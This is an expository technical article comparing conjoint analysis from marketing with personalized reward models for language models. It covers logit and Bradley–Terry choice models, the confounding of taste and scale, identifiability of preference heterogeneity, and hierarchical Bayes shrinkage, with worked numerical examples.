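# Conjoint Analysis and Personalized Reward Models: Learning One Person's Preferences from Few Comparisons

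## What conjoint analysis and personalized reward models estimate

Conjoint analysis is a survey method from marketing that estimates how much each buyer values each feature of a product. The researcher describes products as bundles of features, has a person rate, rank or choose between them, and infers the values that would explain the answers. A personalized reward model does a similar job for text. It takes a prompt, a language model's response and a particular user, and returns a score for how much that user is likely to favour the response. Both methods infer numbers that describe one person's preferences from a handful of that person's choices, and their equations are nearly the same. Marketing researchers have worked on this problem for more than fifty years, and people who train language models took it up recently.

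### Two cameras and two answers

Suppose a shopper chooses between a light $300 camera with a short zoom and a heavy $500 camera with a long zoom. She takes the second. Her choice suggests that a long zoom is worth more to her than $200 and a lighter camera together, though one choice can't reveal her exact tastes. Another choice, in which the long zoom costs $400 extra, would narrow the estimate. Later she asks a chatbot how compound interest works and is shown two answers, one of 300 words with a worked example and one of 100 words without. She picks the long one. By the same reasoning, the worked example was apparently worth reading 200 more words.

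Price, zoom and weight are *attributes*, properties on which the options differ, and $300 and $500 are two *levels* of the price attribute. Utility is only a number that is higher for things a person likes better, and a *part-worth* is the utility that one person assigns to one level. According to *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis* (Green, Krieger and Wind, 2001), most conjoint analysts take the utility of a whole product to be the sum of the part-worths of its levels, which is called *additive utility*. Suppose the shopper's part-worths are 0.9 for the $300 price, 2.0 for the long zoom and 0.3 for the low weight, with 0 for the other level of each attribute. Camera A then has a utility of 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, and camera B has a utility of 2.0.

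Additivity is a strong assumption, because it means the long zoom adds the same 2.0 to a cheap camera as to an expensive one. Orme (2010), in *A Short History of Conjoint Analysis*, counts it among the method's "heroic assumptions" but says the method still tends to work well in practice.

### From utilities to probabilities

If the shopper always took the option with the higher utility, one contradictory answer would refute the whole scheme, and people contradict themselves all the time. A *random utility model* allows for this. In such a model the person chooses the option with the highest sum of systematic utility V, here the added part-worths, and a random error ε:

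U_j = V_j + ε_j

The error stands for inattention, mood, and whatever attributes the researcher left out. If the errors are independent and follow the extreme-value (Gumbel) distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the probability of choosing option j from a set is

P(j) = e^(V_j) / Σ_k e^(V_k)

This is the *logit model*. With only two options, dividing top and bottom by e^(V_1) gives

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V_1 − V_2))) = σ(V_1 − V_2)

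where σ is the sigmoid, the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. For the cameras, σ(2.0 − 1.2) = σ(0.8) = 0.69. A person with these part-worths takes camera B about seven times in ten, so a single choice of A would be only weak evidence against them. (Doubling every part-worth would raise the figure to 0.83 without changing the order of preference; this is the matter of scale, which the next section takes up.)

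The two-option formula is also called the *Bradley–Terry model*, after the statisticians who published it in 1952 as a way of turning paired comparisons into scores. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on training language models with human feedback, describes it as the backbone of reward modelling. Replacing V with r(x, y), the reward for response y to prompt x, gives the probability that a person prefers one response to another. This substitution involves no approximation. In the original Bradley–Terry setting each item has its own score, whereas in conjoint analysis the score depends on the item's attributes, so an analyst can predict choices among cameras that nobody has seen yet. A reward model must also score new items, because almost every response it is given is new.

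### The reward as a utility

To make the reward personal, write it for user u as

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is a list of features of the prompt and response, w_u is the list of user u's *individual weights*, and the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) builds its personalized reward model this way. For the woman with the compound-interest question, suppose the features are length in hundreds of words and the presence of a worked example (1 or 0), with weights of −0.6 and 2.0. The long answer scores 3 × (−0.6) + 2.0 = 0.2 and the short one scores −0.6. The difference is 0.8, so she picks the long answer with probability 0.69, the same probability with which she picked camera B.

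In *Optimization-Based and Machine-Learning Methods for Conjoint Analysis*, Toubia, Evgeniou and Hauser write the conjoint version as the first product's attribute vector minus the second's, multiplied by the person's part-worths, plus an error. The person chooses the first product if the total is positive. With logit errors, the two models correspond as follows.

| | Conjoint analysis | Personalized reward model |
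|---|---|---|
| Options in a comparison | Two product profiles | Two responses, y_1 and y_2, to one prompt x |
| Description of an option | Attribute vector z | Feature vector φ(x, y) |
| What belongs to the person | Part-worths w_u | Reward weights w_u |
| Systematic utility | w_u · z | w_u · φ(x, y) |
| Difference behind the choice | w_u · (z_1 − z_2) | w_u · (φ(x, y_1) − φ(x, y_2)) |
| Probability of choosing option 1 | σ of the difference | σ of the difference |

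The two methods correspond closely in the weights w but much less in the features φ. A marketing researcher lists the camera's attributes before the survey and can vary them freely, for example by putting a long zoom on both cheap and expensive models. Responses have no such predefined list of attributes. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a neural network on many users' comparisons to produce the features, then had GPT-4 name them, with labels such as "Informal vs. Formal". The camera survey also has no counterpart to the prompt. A user may want length in a tutorial but not in a condolence note, and since w_u is the same for every prompt, φ has to account for the difference.

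### What the scores are for

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual training procedure, people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model to maximize the probability of the recorded choices under the Bradley–Terry formula. They then train the language model to produce responses that earn higher rewards. Developers can also use rewards at inference, when the model is answering users. They can generate several responses and return the one with the highest reward, or use the reward to steer the text as the model writes it. Using rewards at inference suits personalization because training a separate language model for every user would cost far too much.

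Shenfeld and colleagues tested the inference approach on 28 volunteers. They fitted each person's weights to 15 comparisons, then showed that person 15 more pairs, each with a default GPT-4o answer and a version personalized to those weights. The volunteers preferred the personalized version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Some of that margin may come from features that nearly everybody liked, because the personalized version was compared with the default answer rather than one chosen to suit people on average.

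Marketers use their estimates to forecast market share. In the market simulators that Orme describes, the analyst adds up each competing product's part-worths for each respondent, assigns the respondent to the product with the highest total, and calculates each product's share. A mistaken part-worth makes the forecast somewhat wrong, but a mistaken reward can do more damage because a search for high-scoring responses will tend to find the ones that the reward model overrates. Lambert warns that this kind of over-optimization amplifies the biases in preference data.

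Standard practice also fits a single reward function to everyone's comparisons, which makes it a *pooled model*. According to Lambert, that one number combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste with the annotator's culture and even the interface the annotator used. Suppose that 70% of users have the weights given above, while the other 30% mind length more and weight it at −1.4. For this minority the long answer scores −2.2 and the short one −1.4, so they pick the long one only 31% of the time. Over the whole population the long answer wins 0.7 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 0.31 = 58% of comparisons, and a pooled model that fits this pair well will score it about 0.3 higher than the short one. That understates the majority's preference and reverses the minority's. A system that maximizes the pooled reward gives everybody the long answer. Collecting more comparisons from the same population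 only makes the estimate of 0.3 more precise, because a pooled model cannot represent *heterogeneity*, the variation of weights between people.

### How marketing arrived at choice tasks

The idea of asking people directly about trade-offs predates the term "conjoint analysis". In 1931, the psychologist Leon Thurstone proposed to a meeting of economists that one might ask people how many pairs of shoes, together with six hats, would be just as good as eight hats and eight pairs of shoes (Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train, 2019, *Foundations of Stated Preference Elicitation*). The economists were sceptical, and the idea had little influence on the study of demand for about forty years.

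In 1964, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a theory of conjoint measurement. They showed that if a person's ranking of combinations is consistent in certain ways, one can assign numbers to the levels of each attribute so that their sums reproduce the ranking. For cameras, one condition is that anyone who prefers a long zoom to a short one when both cameras cost $300 must also prefer it when both cost $500. The ranking alone then gives something close to a measurement, although the theory did not allow for error.

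Paul Green, a marketing professor, and Vithala Rao brought this into marketing in a 1971 article to study buyers. Green (1986) recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* that they wanted a complement to perceptual maps, which place products in a space according to how consumers perceive them. Green and his co-authors later wrote that these maps had proved better at diagnosis than at prediction, and that a position on the map was hard to translate into something a manufacturer could change. Conjoint analysis avoided this difficulty because the researcher specified the attributes, but learned reward features bring it back to some extent.

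In the early studies, a respondent sorted perhaps eighteen cards, each describing one product, from best to worst. Researchers soon got better data by having respondents rate each card, and they analyzed the ratings with ordinary regression. Meanwhile Richard Johnson, a practitioner who did not yet know of this work, had a client with 28 product features to test. According to *History of ACA* (Johnson, 2001), his first study gave each respondent 42 tables to fill in, each ranking the combinations of two attributes, and he could only hope that respondents kept paying attention. In the mid-1970s his team moved the questions onto computer terminals and asked about one pair at a time, such as a $1,000 laptop weighing 7 pounds or a $2,000 one weighing 3. A later version for the Apple II updated the estimated part-worths after every answer and picked the next question to reduce the remaining uncertainty.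 Johnson's company, Sawtooth Software, began selling a software package for these adaptive interviews in 1985.

The logit model came to conjoint analysis from econometrics, where Daniel McFadden had worked out how to analyze choices among several alternatives by 1974. Jordan Louviere and George Woodworth designed conjoint surveys around choice tasks in 1983, and McFadden surveyed ways to turn data from conjoint experiments into demand forecasts in *The Choice Theory Approach to Market Research* (1986). Choice tasks were attractive because they were more realistic than ratings, since shoppers do not rate products on a scale before buying one. Ben-Akiva and colleagues judged that the early ratings had been useful for segmenting buyers but unreliable for predicting demand.

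Choice tasks are realistic, but each answer provides little information. As Orme points out, a respondent has to read several full descriptions and then reveals only which one is best, not by how much. Through the 1980s this was typically too little to model each person, so analysts used pooled models. Estimating individual part-worths from choice data became practical only in the 1990s, with hierarchical Bayes, which estimates the population and each of its members together.

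Developers of reward models have accepted the same loss of information. Some have had annotators grade their preference on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that almost everyone reduces the grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Johnson began with either-or answers and switched to a graded scale when he found that it captured more information.

### Why there are never enough answers

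Green and colleagues describe a credit card study that illustrates this shortage. The cards had 12 attributes with 35 levels in all. Setting one level of each attribute to zero leaves 23 part-worths to estimate for each person. A well-chosen set of 64 of the 186,624 possible cards is enough to estimate them all, but few people will patiently judge that many. Each respondent saw eight, and the researchers made up for the missing information by also having respondents rate the levels and attributes directly. In choice-based surveys, a respondent may face ten or more scenarios, and each answer shows only which option they chose. Ten choices between two options have at most 1,024 possible outcomes, which is few for distinguishing people who may differ on 23 part-worths.

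If an analyst fits nearly as many part-worths as there are answers, the estimated part-worths will match those answers very well, including their errors, but predict new answers badly. Toubia and colleagues add that online surveys worsen this problem because respondents answer fewer questions, take less care and can quit whenever they like.

The starting point is worse still for chatbots. Shenfeld and colleagues estimate that training a separate reward model for one user typically takes thousands of comparisons. They share φ among all users because 10 to 20 answers may then be enough to estimate the weights. Even that is a lot to ask of someone who opened a chatbot to get a letter written. The study's volunteers had agreed to make 30 comparisons, and an ordinary user will probably make fewer. The comparisons that user happens to see also haven't been designed for the purpose. Lambert gives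 an example of two very similar responses that ChatGPT showed a user side by side. When two responses have almost the same features, φ(x, y_1) − φ(x, y_2) is near zero, the predicted probability is near one half for any moderate weights, and the user's click gives almost no information about what that user wants.

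## What comparisons can and cannot reveal about a person

More answers would help, but some facts about a person stay hidden however many comparisons she makes. Statisticians say that data *identify* a quantity if unlimited data of the same kind would leave only one possible value for it. Comparisons don't identify how satisfied a person is overall, or whether someone who answers inconsistently has weak preferences or is careless. If each person answers only once, an analyst may be unable to tell whether people's preferences differ at all.

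### Only differences count

The logit formula contains only the difference V_1 − V_2, so adding the same number to both utilities changes nothing. Had the two answers about compound interest scored 10.2 and 9.4 instead of 0.2 and −0.6, the woman would still pick the long one with probability 0.69. In a reward model the added number can be any function of the prompt, c(x), because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt:

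[r(x, y_1) + c(x)] − [r(x, y_2) + c(x)] = r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)

Rewards for different prompts are therefore not comparable. A score of 3 for a recipe and 1 for a tax answer doesn't mean that the user liked the recipe better. The analyst also can't estimate a weight for a feature that describes only the prompt, such as its topic, because the feature has the same value for both responses and cancels out. The topic can matter only in combination with a feature of the response, as it does for the user who wants long tutorials but not long condolence notes.

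Conjoint analysts deal with the same limit when they set one level of each attribute to zero. To learn whether someone would buy at all, they add an option to buy nothing, which gives the products a common reference point. A chatbot could offer a "neither is good enough" button, though what a user considers good enough may change from prompt to prompt.

### Weights and noise enter as a product

Now let the size of the random error vary, by multiplying it by a number s:

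U_j = w · z_j + s ε_j, which gives P(1 over 2) = σ( w · (z_1 − z_2) / s )

The choice probability depends on w and s only through the ratio w/s. A person with a weight of 1 and s = 1 therefore has the same choice probabilities as a person with a weight of 2 and s = 2. Analysts usually set s to 1, so the weights they report are values of w/s. Marketers call the overall size of w/s *scale*.

Comparisons can still reveal trade-offs. For the camera shopper, a $200 saving has a part-worth of 0.9 and the long zoom 2.0, so if her utility falls steadily with price, the zoom is worth 2.0/0.9 × $200, or about $444. Doubling both part-worths doesn't change that figure. For this reason, some analysts fix the price weight at 1, which puts every other weight in dollars and leaves scale as a separate number. A response has no price, but its length can serve as the unit instead. For the woman with weights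 of −0.6 per hundred words and 2.0 for a worked example, the example makes up for about 333 extra words.

Suppose a man has weights of −0.3 and 1.0. He makes the same trade-off between words and examples as she does, but he picks the long answer with probability σ(0.4) = 0.60, while she picks it with probability 0.69. He may care half as much as she does, or he may care just as much but give answers that are twice as noisy, and his choices fit both explanations equally well.

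### The dispute over taste and scale

Marketing researchers have argued for decades about how to model such people. The usual model is the *mixed logit*, in which the weights of a logit model vary across the population, typically following a multivariate normal distribution (a bell curve in several dimensions). Hauser, Eggers and Selove (2019), in *The Strategic Implications of Scale in Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, cite a line of work going back to Swait and Louviere in 1993 on how ignoring differences in scale makes estimates of people's relative part-worths less accurate.

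In 2010 Fiebig and co-authors offered a remedy in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*. It gives each person a scale factor as well as tastes. In one version,

w_u = k_u (w̄ + η_u)

where w̄ is the average taste, η_u is the person's departure from it, and k_u stretches or shrinks all of that person's weights together. It is tempting to read k_u as a measure of how carefully person u answers.

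Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models*, showed that the mixed logit already allows for differences in scale, and that the generalized model is a restricted form of it. The reason is easiest to see when all weights are positive and log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal distribution. Multiplying a person's weights by k_u adds the same amount, log k_u, to each logarithm. Across people, the weights then tend to be large together or small together, which is a correlation, and a mixed logit with correlated weights can represent it. (A mixed logit that forces the weights to be independent can't, and analysts who used one had a real problem.)

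Hess and Train have the stronger argument about interpretation. If the generalized model fits well, the analyst learns something about the shape of the distribution of w/s, but not whether people with small weights are careless or indifferent.

An analyst can identify the *ratio* of scales between two situations, provided that tastes are the same in both. Hauser and colleagues used this ratio in a smartwatch study with 1,044 people, who were each shown 16 sets of three watches that differed in case colour, face, band and price. Some saw mostly text and had nothing at stake. Others saw realistic images and knew that one respondent in 500 would receive a watch and cash worth $500 in total, depending on their answers. Three weeks later everyone chose from twelve watches or none, a task meant to resemble a real market. The estimated scales, relative to the text survey, were as follows.

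| | Survey choices | Choices three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Text, nothing at stake | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Realistic images, prize at stake | 0.86 | 0.61 |

The text survey had the highest scale, but its estimates predicted only 24% of later choices, compared with 39% for the realistic survey (guessing would get 7.7%). So a high scale does not prove that the data are good. People may answer simple questions consistently but choose differently in a shop.

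Hauser and colleagues also asked which business decisions depend on scale. The amount a buyer would pay for a silver case over a gold one doesn't depend on it, because that amount is a ratio. Scale does affect competitive prices, because at a higher scale buyers switch more readily for a small discount and firms must compete harder on price. They simulated a market with two firms at different scales, keeping the relative part-worths the same. The first firm chose silver, which about two thirds of people preferred. With scale at 0.8, the second firm earned 81.2 units of profit by choosing gold and 72.7 by copying silver. At 0.4, it earned 106.6 with gold and 112.6 with silver. Its best choice changed near 0.6, so it would choose gold based on the text survey's unadjusted scale and silver based on the adjusted one. Nobody observed the scale of the actual market, and the later task is only a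 stand-in for it.

### When the size of a reward matters

Best-of-N selection, which returns the highest-scoring of N responses, depends only on the order of the rewards. Multiplying all of a user's rewards by two, or adding a constant for the prompt, doesn't change which response is selected, so the man and the woman above get the same answer.

Training is different. Developers usually penalize the model for moving away from a reference model, normally the one they started with, so it has to trade reward against that penalty. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give the known solution to this problem:

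π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model produces response y, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A constant c(x) added to the reward still cancels, because it multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor. But doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β.

Suppose that the reference model gives the long and the short answer equally often, and β = 0.2. For the woman, the rewards differ by 0.8, so training raises the odds of the long answer to e^4, about 55 to 1, and she gets it 98% of the time. For the man, they differ by 0.4, so the odds are e^2, about 7 to 1, and he gets the long answer 88% of the time. This weaker personalization is appropriate if he doesn't much mind which answer he gets. If he minds a great deal but was distracted because he made his comparisons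 on a crowded bus, it is weaker than his preferences warrant.

A developer could rescale everybody's weights to the same overall size, but for a user with no real preferences this would amplify any chance patterns in their answers. Differences in scale can also affect best-of-N selection if the system adds the personal reward to another score, such as one for accuracy. The man's tastes would then count for half as much against accuracy as the woman's. The smartwatch results suggest that rewards fitted to answers from a labelling session may also be too large for ordinary use. To check this, a developer would have to compare the rewards with choices that users make in real work.

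### One answer per person

Differences between people raise a harder problem. Suppose two responses differ by 1 in a single feature, such as the presence of a worked example. In an indifferent population everyone gives that feature a weight of 0, while in a divided population half the people give it +5 and the other half −5.

Asking each person only once can't distinguish an indifferent population from a divided one. Indifferent people pick at random, so 50% choose the worked example. In the divided population, the half who like worked examples choose it with probability σ(5) = 0.9933 and the half who dislike them choose it with probability 0.0067, so the average is again 50%. Adding a million respondents wouldn't reveal the difference, even though personalization is pointless for the indifferent population and very useful for the divided one.

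If each person answers the same question twice with independent errors, someone who chooses the example with probability p gives the same answer both times with probability p² + (1 − p)². That is 50% for the indifferent population and 0.9933² + 0.0067², about 98.7%, for the divided one. The errors need to be independent because people who remember their first answer and repeat it will appear to have firm tastes. A second question using a different pair of responses with the same feature difference would work as well, and memory would interfere less.

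*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) generalizes this result without a utility model. Code the answers as +1 and −1, and let m_u be person u's average answer to a given question over many repetitions. Let μ be the average of m_u over people and τ its variance, which measures lasting disagreement. Anonymous answers identify μ but not τ. For example, if 70% of answers favour one response, μ is 0.4. Everyone may be choosing that response 70% of the time, in which case τ = 0, or 70% of people may always choose it and 30% never, in which case τ = 0.84. Repeated answers from the same people identify τ, because it equals the covariance between a person's two answers. Equivalently, τ/2 is the rate at which two strangers disagree minus the rate at which a person disagrees with herself. In the earlier example of an evenly divided population, these rates are 50% and 1.3%.

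Some people have no preference or would refuse to choose, but the interface forces them to click on something. If they click at random, repeating the questions can't distinguish them from people with noisy preferences. Only a "no preference" button would separate the two groups. Saravanan and colleagues prove that an analyst needs both repeated questions and such a button to measure all three quantities: the average preference, the lasting disagreement and the share of people who wouldn't choose.

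Repeating a comparison helps separate lasting differences between people from momentary noise, but it doesn't solve the problem of scale, because someone who contradicts himself may be either careless or nearly indifferent between the options.

### A third option

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that the distribution of weights cannot be recovered when each person chooses only once between two responses, even with unlimited people and many different comparisons. The result assumes logit errors and a reward that is linear in known features. For example, if half the population has weights w and half has −w, every possible comparison splits evenly, whatever w is.

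A series expansion shows what goes missing. For one feature that differs by d,

σ(wd) = 1/2 + wd/4 − (wd)³/48 + …

and all the later powers are odd too. Averaged over people, the answers depend on the mean of w, the mean of w³ and so on. The mean of w², which an analyst needs for the variance, never appears.

The difference between an indifferent population and a divided one does appear with three options. If one response has a worked example and two don't, a person chooses the one with the example with probability e^w / (e^w + 2), where w is the weight that person puts on examples. In the indifferent population, 33.3% choose it. In the divided population, people who like examples nearly always choose it and people who dislike them almost never do, so 49.5% choose it overall. A population in which everyone has a weight of 0.67 would also produce 49.5%. To distinguish that population from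 the divided one, the analyst can offer other people two responses with the example and one without. The response without it gets about 20% of the choices if everyone mildly likes examples and about 50% if the population is divided.

The general theorem comes from econometrics. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, proved that choices identify the whole distribution of weights in a mixed logit, with no assumption about its shape. As Chidambaram and colleagues restate the theorem for language models, it has four conditions:

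- There are at least three options.
- The features of each option can take any value in some region around zero. The region may be small, but a feature that is only ever present or absent doesn't qualify, and neither do attributes that always move together.
- People's weights are independent of the features they see.
- The distribution of weights has thin enough tails for its moments (the averages of w, w², w³ and so on) to determine it. The normal distribution qualifies.

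A survey designer can make weights and features independent by assigning questions at random. But chatbot users write their own prompts, so someone who wants terse code will probably see different responses from someone who wants bedtime stories. Even when all four conditions hold, "identified" means recoverable from unlimited data, and estimating high moments from a real sample takes a very large number of answers.

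Chidambaram and colleagues tested the difference on simulated users with three personality types, two of them exact opposites. Each user gave a single answer. Their method sorts users into types and trains a model for each. Moving from two options to three raised its accuracy from 51.5% to 58.4% for one of the opposite types and from 55.0% to 58.4% for the other. For the remaining type, accuracy fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained with knowledge of the true types reached 71% to 77%. The opposite types gained, as expected, but the gain was small, and some of it may arise because a choice among three options carries more information than a choice between two.

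The "necessity" of ternary preferences in their subtitle holds only for single answers without further assumptions. Two binary answers from the same person also reveal the mean of w², since multiplying the two probabilities produces a term in w². A feature that everybody is known to like helps too. In a camera survey, nobody prefers to pay more, which rules out the mirror-image population in which every weight has the opposite sign. The analyst can also assume that w is normal with mean m and variance V. The mean of w³ is then m³ + 3mV, which gives V unless m is zero. But this estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape, and it fails for the even split between +5 and −5, where m is zero.

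### Whether anonymous answers give the average reward

Developers who can't serve each user separately may want a single model that maximizes the average reward over users. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that anonymous comparisons can't, in general, recover even the ranking of responses by that average. They give the example of a chatbot for college applicants that may or may not mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 to the 20% of users who are poor and −1 to everyone else. Its average value over all users is +1.2, but 80% of them would choose the response without it.

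Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, standard reward modelling ranks responses by *Borda count*, the average probability that a response beats a randomly chosen alternative. This ranking matches the ranking by average utility if differences between people behave like independent noise with the same distribution for every response. The two rankings can differ when a minority cares intensely about one kind of response.

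Shirali and colleagues extended the impossibility to choices with random errors, including logit errors. A single comparison between responses A and B shows why. If everyone's reward for A is 0.2 lower than for B, 45% choose A. If a quarter of people rate A higher by 5 and the rest rate it lower by 1, 45% still choose A, even though its average reward is now 0.5 higher than B's. The strength of the quarter's preference barely affects the percentage because the sigmoid is almost flat at 5. *The Sign Estimator* describes the same bias in standard methods, which give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

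These results seem to contradict the series above because they rest on different assumptions. In that series, the mean of w appears in the first term and is therefore identified from binary answers.

| Result | Data | Assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | One choice per person among three or more options | Linear utility, logit errors, features that vary around zero, weights independent of features | The data identify the full distribution of weights |
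| Chidambaram and colleagues | One choice per person between two options | Linear reward, logit errors | The data do not identify the distribution |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues | Unlimited anonymous binary choices | Any utilities; no random error once the hidden context is fixed | No method always recovers the ranking by average utility |
| Shirali and colleagues | Unlimited anonymous binary choices | Any rewards, at least two types of user, choice probabilities that change continuously with reward | No method always recovers the ranking by average reward |

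Suppose that A and B differ in one feature and that rewards are linear in it. The researcher can then write versions of A and B that differ by only a tenth as much. Where everyone mildly prefers B, 49.5% choose A. Where a quarter strongly prefer A, 51.2% choose it, and the majority now chooses the response with the higher average reward. This works because the sigmoid is nearly a straight line for small differences, so preferences affect the percentages nearly in proportion to their strength. However, separating 49.5% from 51.2% by two standard errors takes about 3,500 answers. The impossibility theorems allow each response's reward to be unrelated to all the others, so in their setting nobody can construct the milder comparison.

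This method depends on random error in people's choices. If people always chose the response they liked better, a quarter would choose A however slightly they preferred it. The logit model infers how strongly people prefer a response from how consistently they choose it, so it has to assume that everyone's errors are equally large. If the enthusiastic quarter rated A higher by only 1 but answered five times as carefully as everyone else, the choices would be identical, but the true average would be −0.5 instead of +0.5. The dispute over taste and scale therefore also applies to populations, where it can reverse a ranking.

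Shirali and colleagues then ask how much is gained from knowing who gave which answer. They work with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. If each comparison comes with a second one by the same person, they can estimate how much reward differences vary between people and partly correct the training objective. With an answer from every type of user to every comparison, they can target the average reward exactly by keeping only the unanimous cases. For two types whose rewards favour A by a and b,

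σ(a) σ(b) / [σ(−a) σ(−b)] = e^(a + b)

so the odds that a unanimous verdict goes to A depend on the sum of the rewards. When they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open language model, on data relabelled by three simulated types with different tastes in length, this raised agreement with the true average reward from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO and from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model.

Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of people, any direct method that reliably finds the best policy must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. A developer can avoid this waste by fitting a reward model to each type and averaging the results, so personalized rewards are useful even to someone who wants one model for everybody.

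### Enough answers from one person

If one person answers enough varied comparisons, her own choices identify her weights, up to scale, without any help from the population. The logit formula turns each choice probability into a linear equation:

log[ p / (1 − p) ] = w · (φ(x, y_1) − φ(x, y_2))

The woman with the compound-interest question chooses the answer with 200 more words and a worked example 69% of the time, so twice her length weight plus her example weight is 0.8. When two answers differ only by 200 words, she chooses the longer one 23% of the time, so twice her length weight is −1.2. Her length weight is therefore −0.6 and her example weight is 2.0. In general, as Chidambaram and colleagues note, working out a person's weights requires at least as many independent comparisons as there are weights.

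But estimating a single probability of 69% to within a standard error of five percentage points takes about 85 answers. These can come from different questions, since every comparison that involves length adds information about the length weight, but if there are many weights, 10 or 20 answers in total are too few to estimate them all precisely. Sharing learned features among users, as Shenfeld and colleagues do, leaves fewer weights to estimate. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) takes the same approach, but has to assume that a common list of features can express each person's true reward and that users' weights vary in every direction the list allows. Even under these assumptions, the learned features are unique only up to a rotation or similar change of axes, so a single weight has no fixed meaning.

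## Estimating one person's weights with a population prior

Ten or twenty answers can't determine all of a person's weights, but analysts usually have other evidence. If a thousand other people have answered similar questions, an analyst knows roughly which weights are common and which are rare. The analyst can use that distribution, called a *population prior*, as the starting belief about a new person. Conjoint analysts usually build one with hierarchical Bayes.

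### The model and its sampler

The model is a mixed logit with a third level added:

- Each answer follows the logit formula, so person u picks option 1 with probability σ(w_u · (z_1 − z_2)).
- Weights vary between people according to a multivariate normal distribution, w_u ~ N(μ, Σ).
- The analyst doesn't know μ or Σ either, and gives them priors of their own: a normal distribution for μ and an inverse-Wishart distribution for Σ.

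Here μ is the list of average weights. Σ is the covariance matrix, with the variance of each weight on its diagonal and the covariances between weights elsewhere. The inverse-Wishart is a standard distribution over such matrices. To use it, the analyst supplies a guess Σ_0 and a number n_0, which is roughly how many respondents' worth of evidence the guess should count for. (The normal distribution at the middle level is a convenience, and some populations fit it badly.)

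By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a set of weights given the answers is proportional to the probability of the answers under those weights times the prior probability of the weights. The result is the *posterior* distribution. For this model, the posterior covers thousands of unknowns at once and has no usable formula. Allenby, Rossi and McCulloch (2005), in *Hierarchical Bayes Models*, a guide for practitioners, explain that Markov chain Monte Carlo overcame this obstacle in the early 1990s. This family of methods replaces the formula with a long series of random draws.

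1. For each person, draw w_u given that person's answers and the current μ and Σ.
2. Draw μ given everybody's current weights and Σ. If the prior on μ is vague, the draw comes from a normal distribution centred on the average of the current weights, with covariance Σ/N for N people.
3. Draw Σ given everybody's current weights and μ. The draw falls near a compromise between the guess Σ_0 and the actual spread of the current weights around μ.

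The first step usually works by trial moves. Suppose the only feature is whether a response includes a worked example, μ is currently 0.5, and the population variance is 1. A user has picked the response with the example in three comparisons out of four, and his current weight is 0.5. The computer tries a move to 1.5. That weight makes his answers 1.09 times as probable, but it is only 0.61 times as common in the population. The computer therefore makes the move with probability 1.09 × 0.61 ≈ 0.66 and otherwise leaves the weight at 0.5.

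As Allenby and his co-authors point out, the answers inform steps 2 and 3 only through the individual weights, which keeps those steps simple. The population estimates also inform the individual weights, because the new μ and Σ enter step 1 of the next cycle. After enough cycles the draws settle into the posterior distribution, and the analyst discards the early ones. When a new person arrives, the analyst can hold μ and Σ fixed and run only step 1 for that person. Before that person's first answer (the *cold start*), the belief about their weights is N(μ, Σ).

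The estimation produces many draws of each person's weights instead of a single estimate, and the spread of the draws shows how much remains unknown. This uncertainty affects predictions. If a person's utility difference between two options is exactly 2, the choice probability is σ(2) = 0.88. If the draws of that difference average 2 but have a variance of 4, the average of σ over the draws is only about 0.78. An analyst who uses only the average weights will therefore be overconfident.

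### Shrinkage

With one weight, and errors that are close to normal, the posterior has a simple form. Let v be the variance of the weight in the population, ŵ the estimate from one person's own answers, and e the error variance of that estimate. Then

posterior mean = (μ/v + ŵ/e) / (1/v + 1/e)

The posterior mean averages the population mean and the estimate from the person's own answers, counting each in proportion to its precision, the reciprocal of its variance. Suppose people on average give worked examples a weight of 0.5, with variance 1, and one woman's answers suggest −1, with an error variance of 2. The posterior mean is (0.5 − 0.5)/1.5 = 0, which treats her as indifferent even though her answers suggest she dislikes worked examples. If further answers confirm the −1 and reduce the error variance to 0.5, the posterior mean becomes (0.5 − 2)/3 = −0.5. Ten comparisons would give roughly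 that error variance if the responses in each differed only in whether they included a worked example. Responses in real comparisons differ in several ways at once, so each comparison provides less information about any one of them.

This pull toward the average is called *shrinkage*. It makes individual estimates better on average, but not for everyone. When e is 2 in this example, the shrunken estimate has a smaller expected squared error than the raw one for anyone whose true weight lies within two standard deviations of the mean, and a larger one for the remaining 5% or so. People with such unusual tastes have to answer more questions before the model fits them.

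### Consistent answers and infinite weights

The prior also prevents infinite weight estimates, which can occur even when the answers contain no noise. Suppose a user picks the response with the worked example five times out of five. If w is the user's weight on worked examples, the probability of those answers is σ(w)^5, which is 0.53 at w = 2, 0.97 at w = 5 and 0.9998 at w = 10. The probability keeps rising with w, so without a prior the best-fitting weight is infinite, and the fitted model would predict with complete certainty after only five choices.

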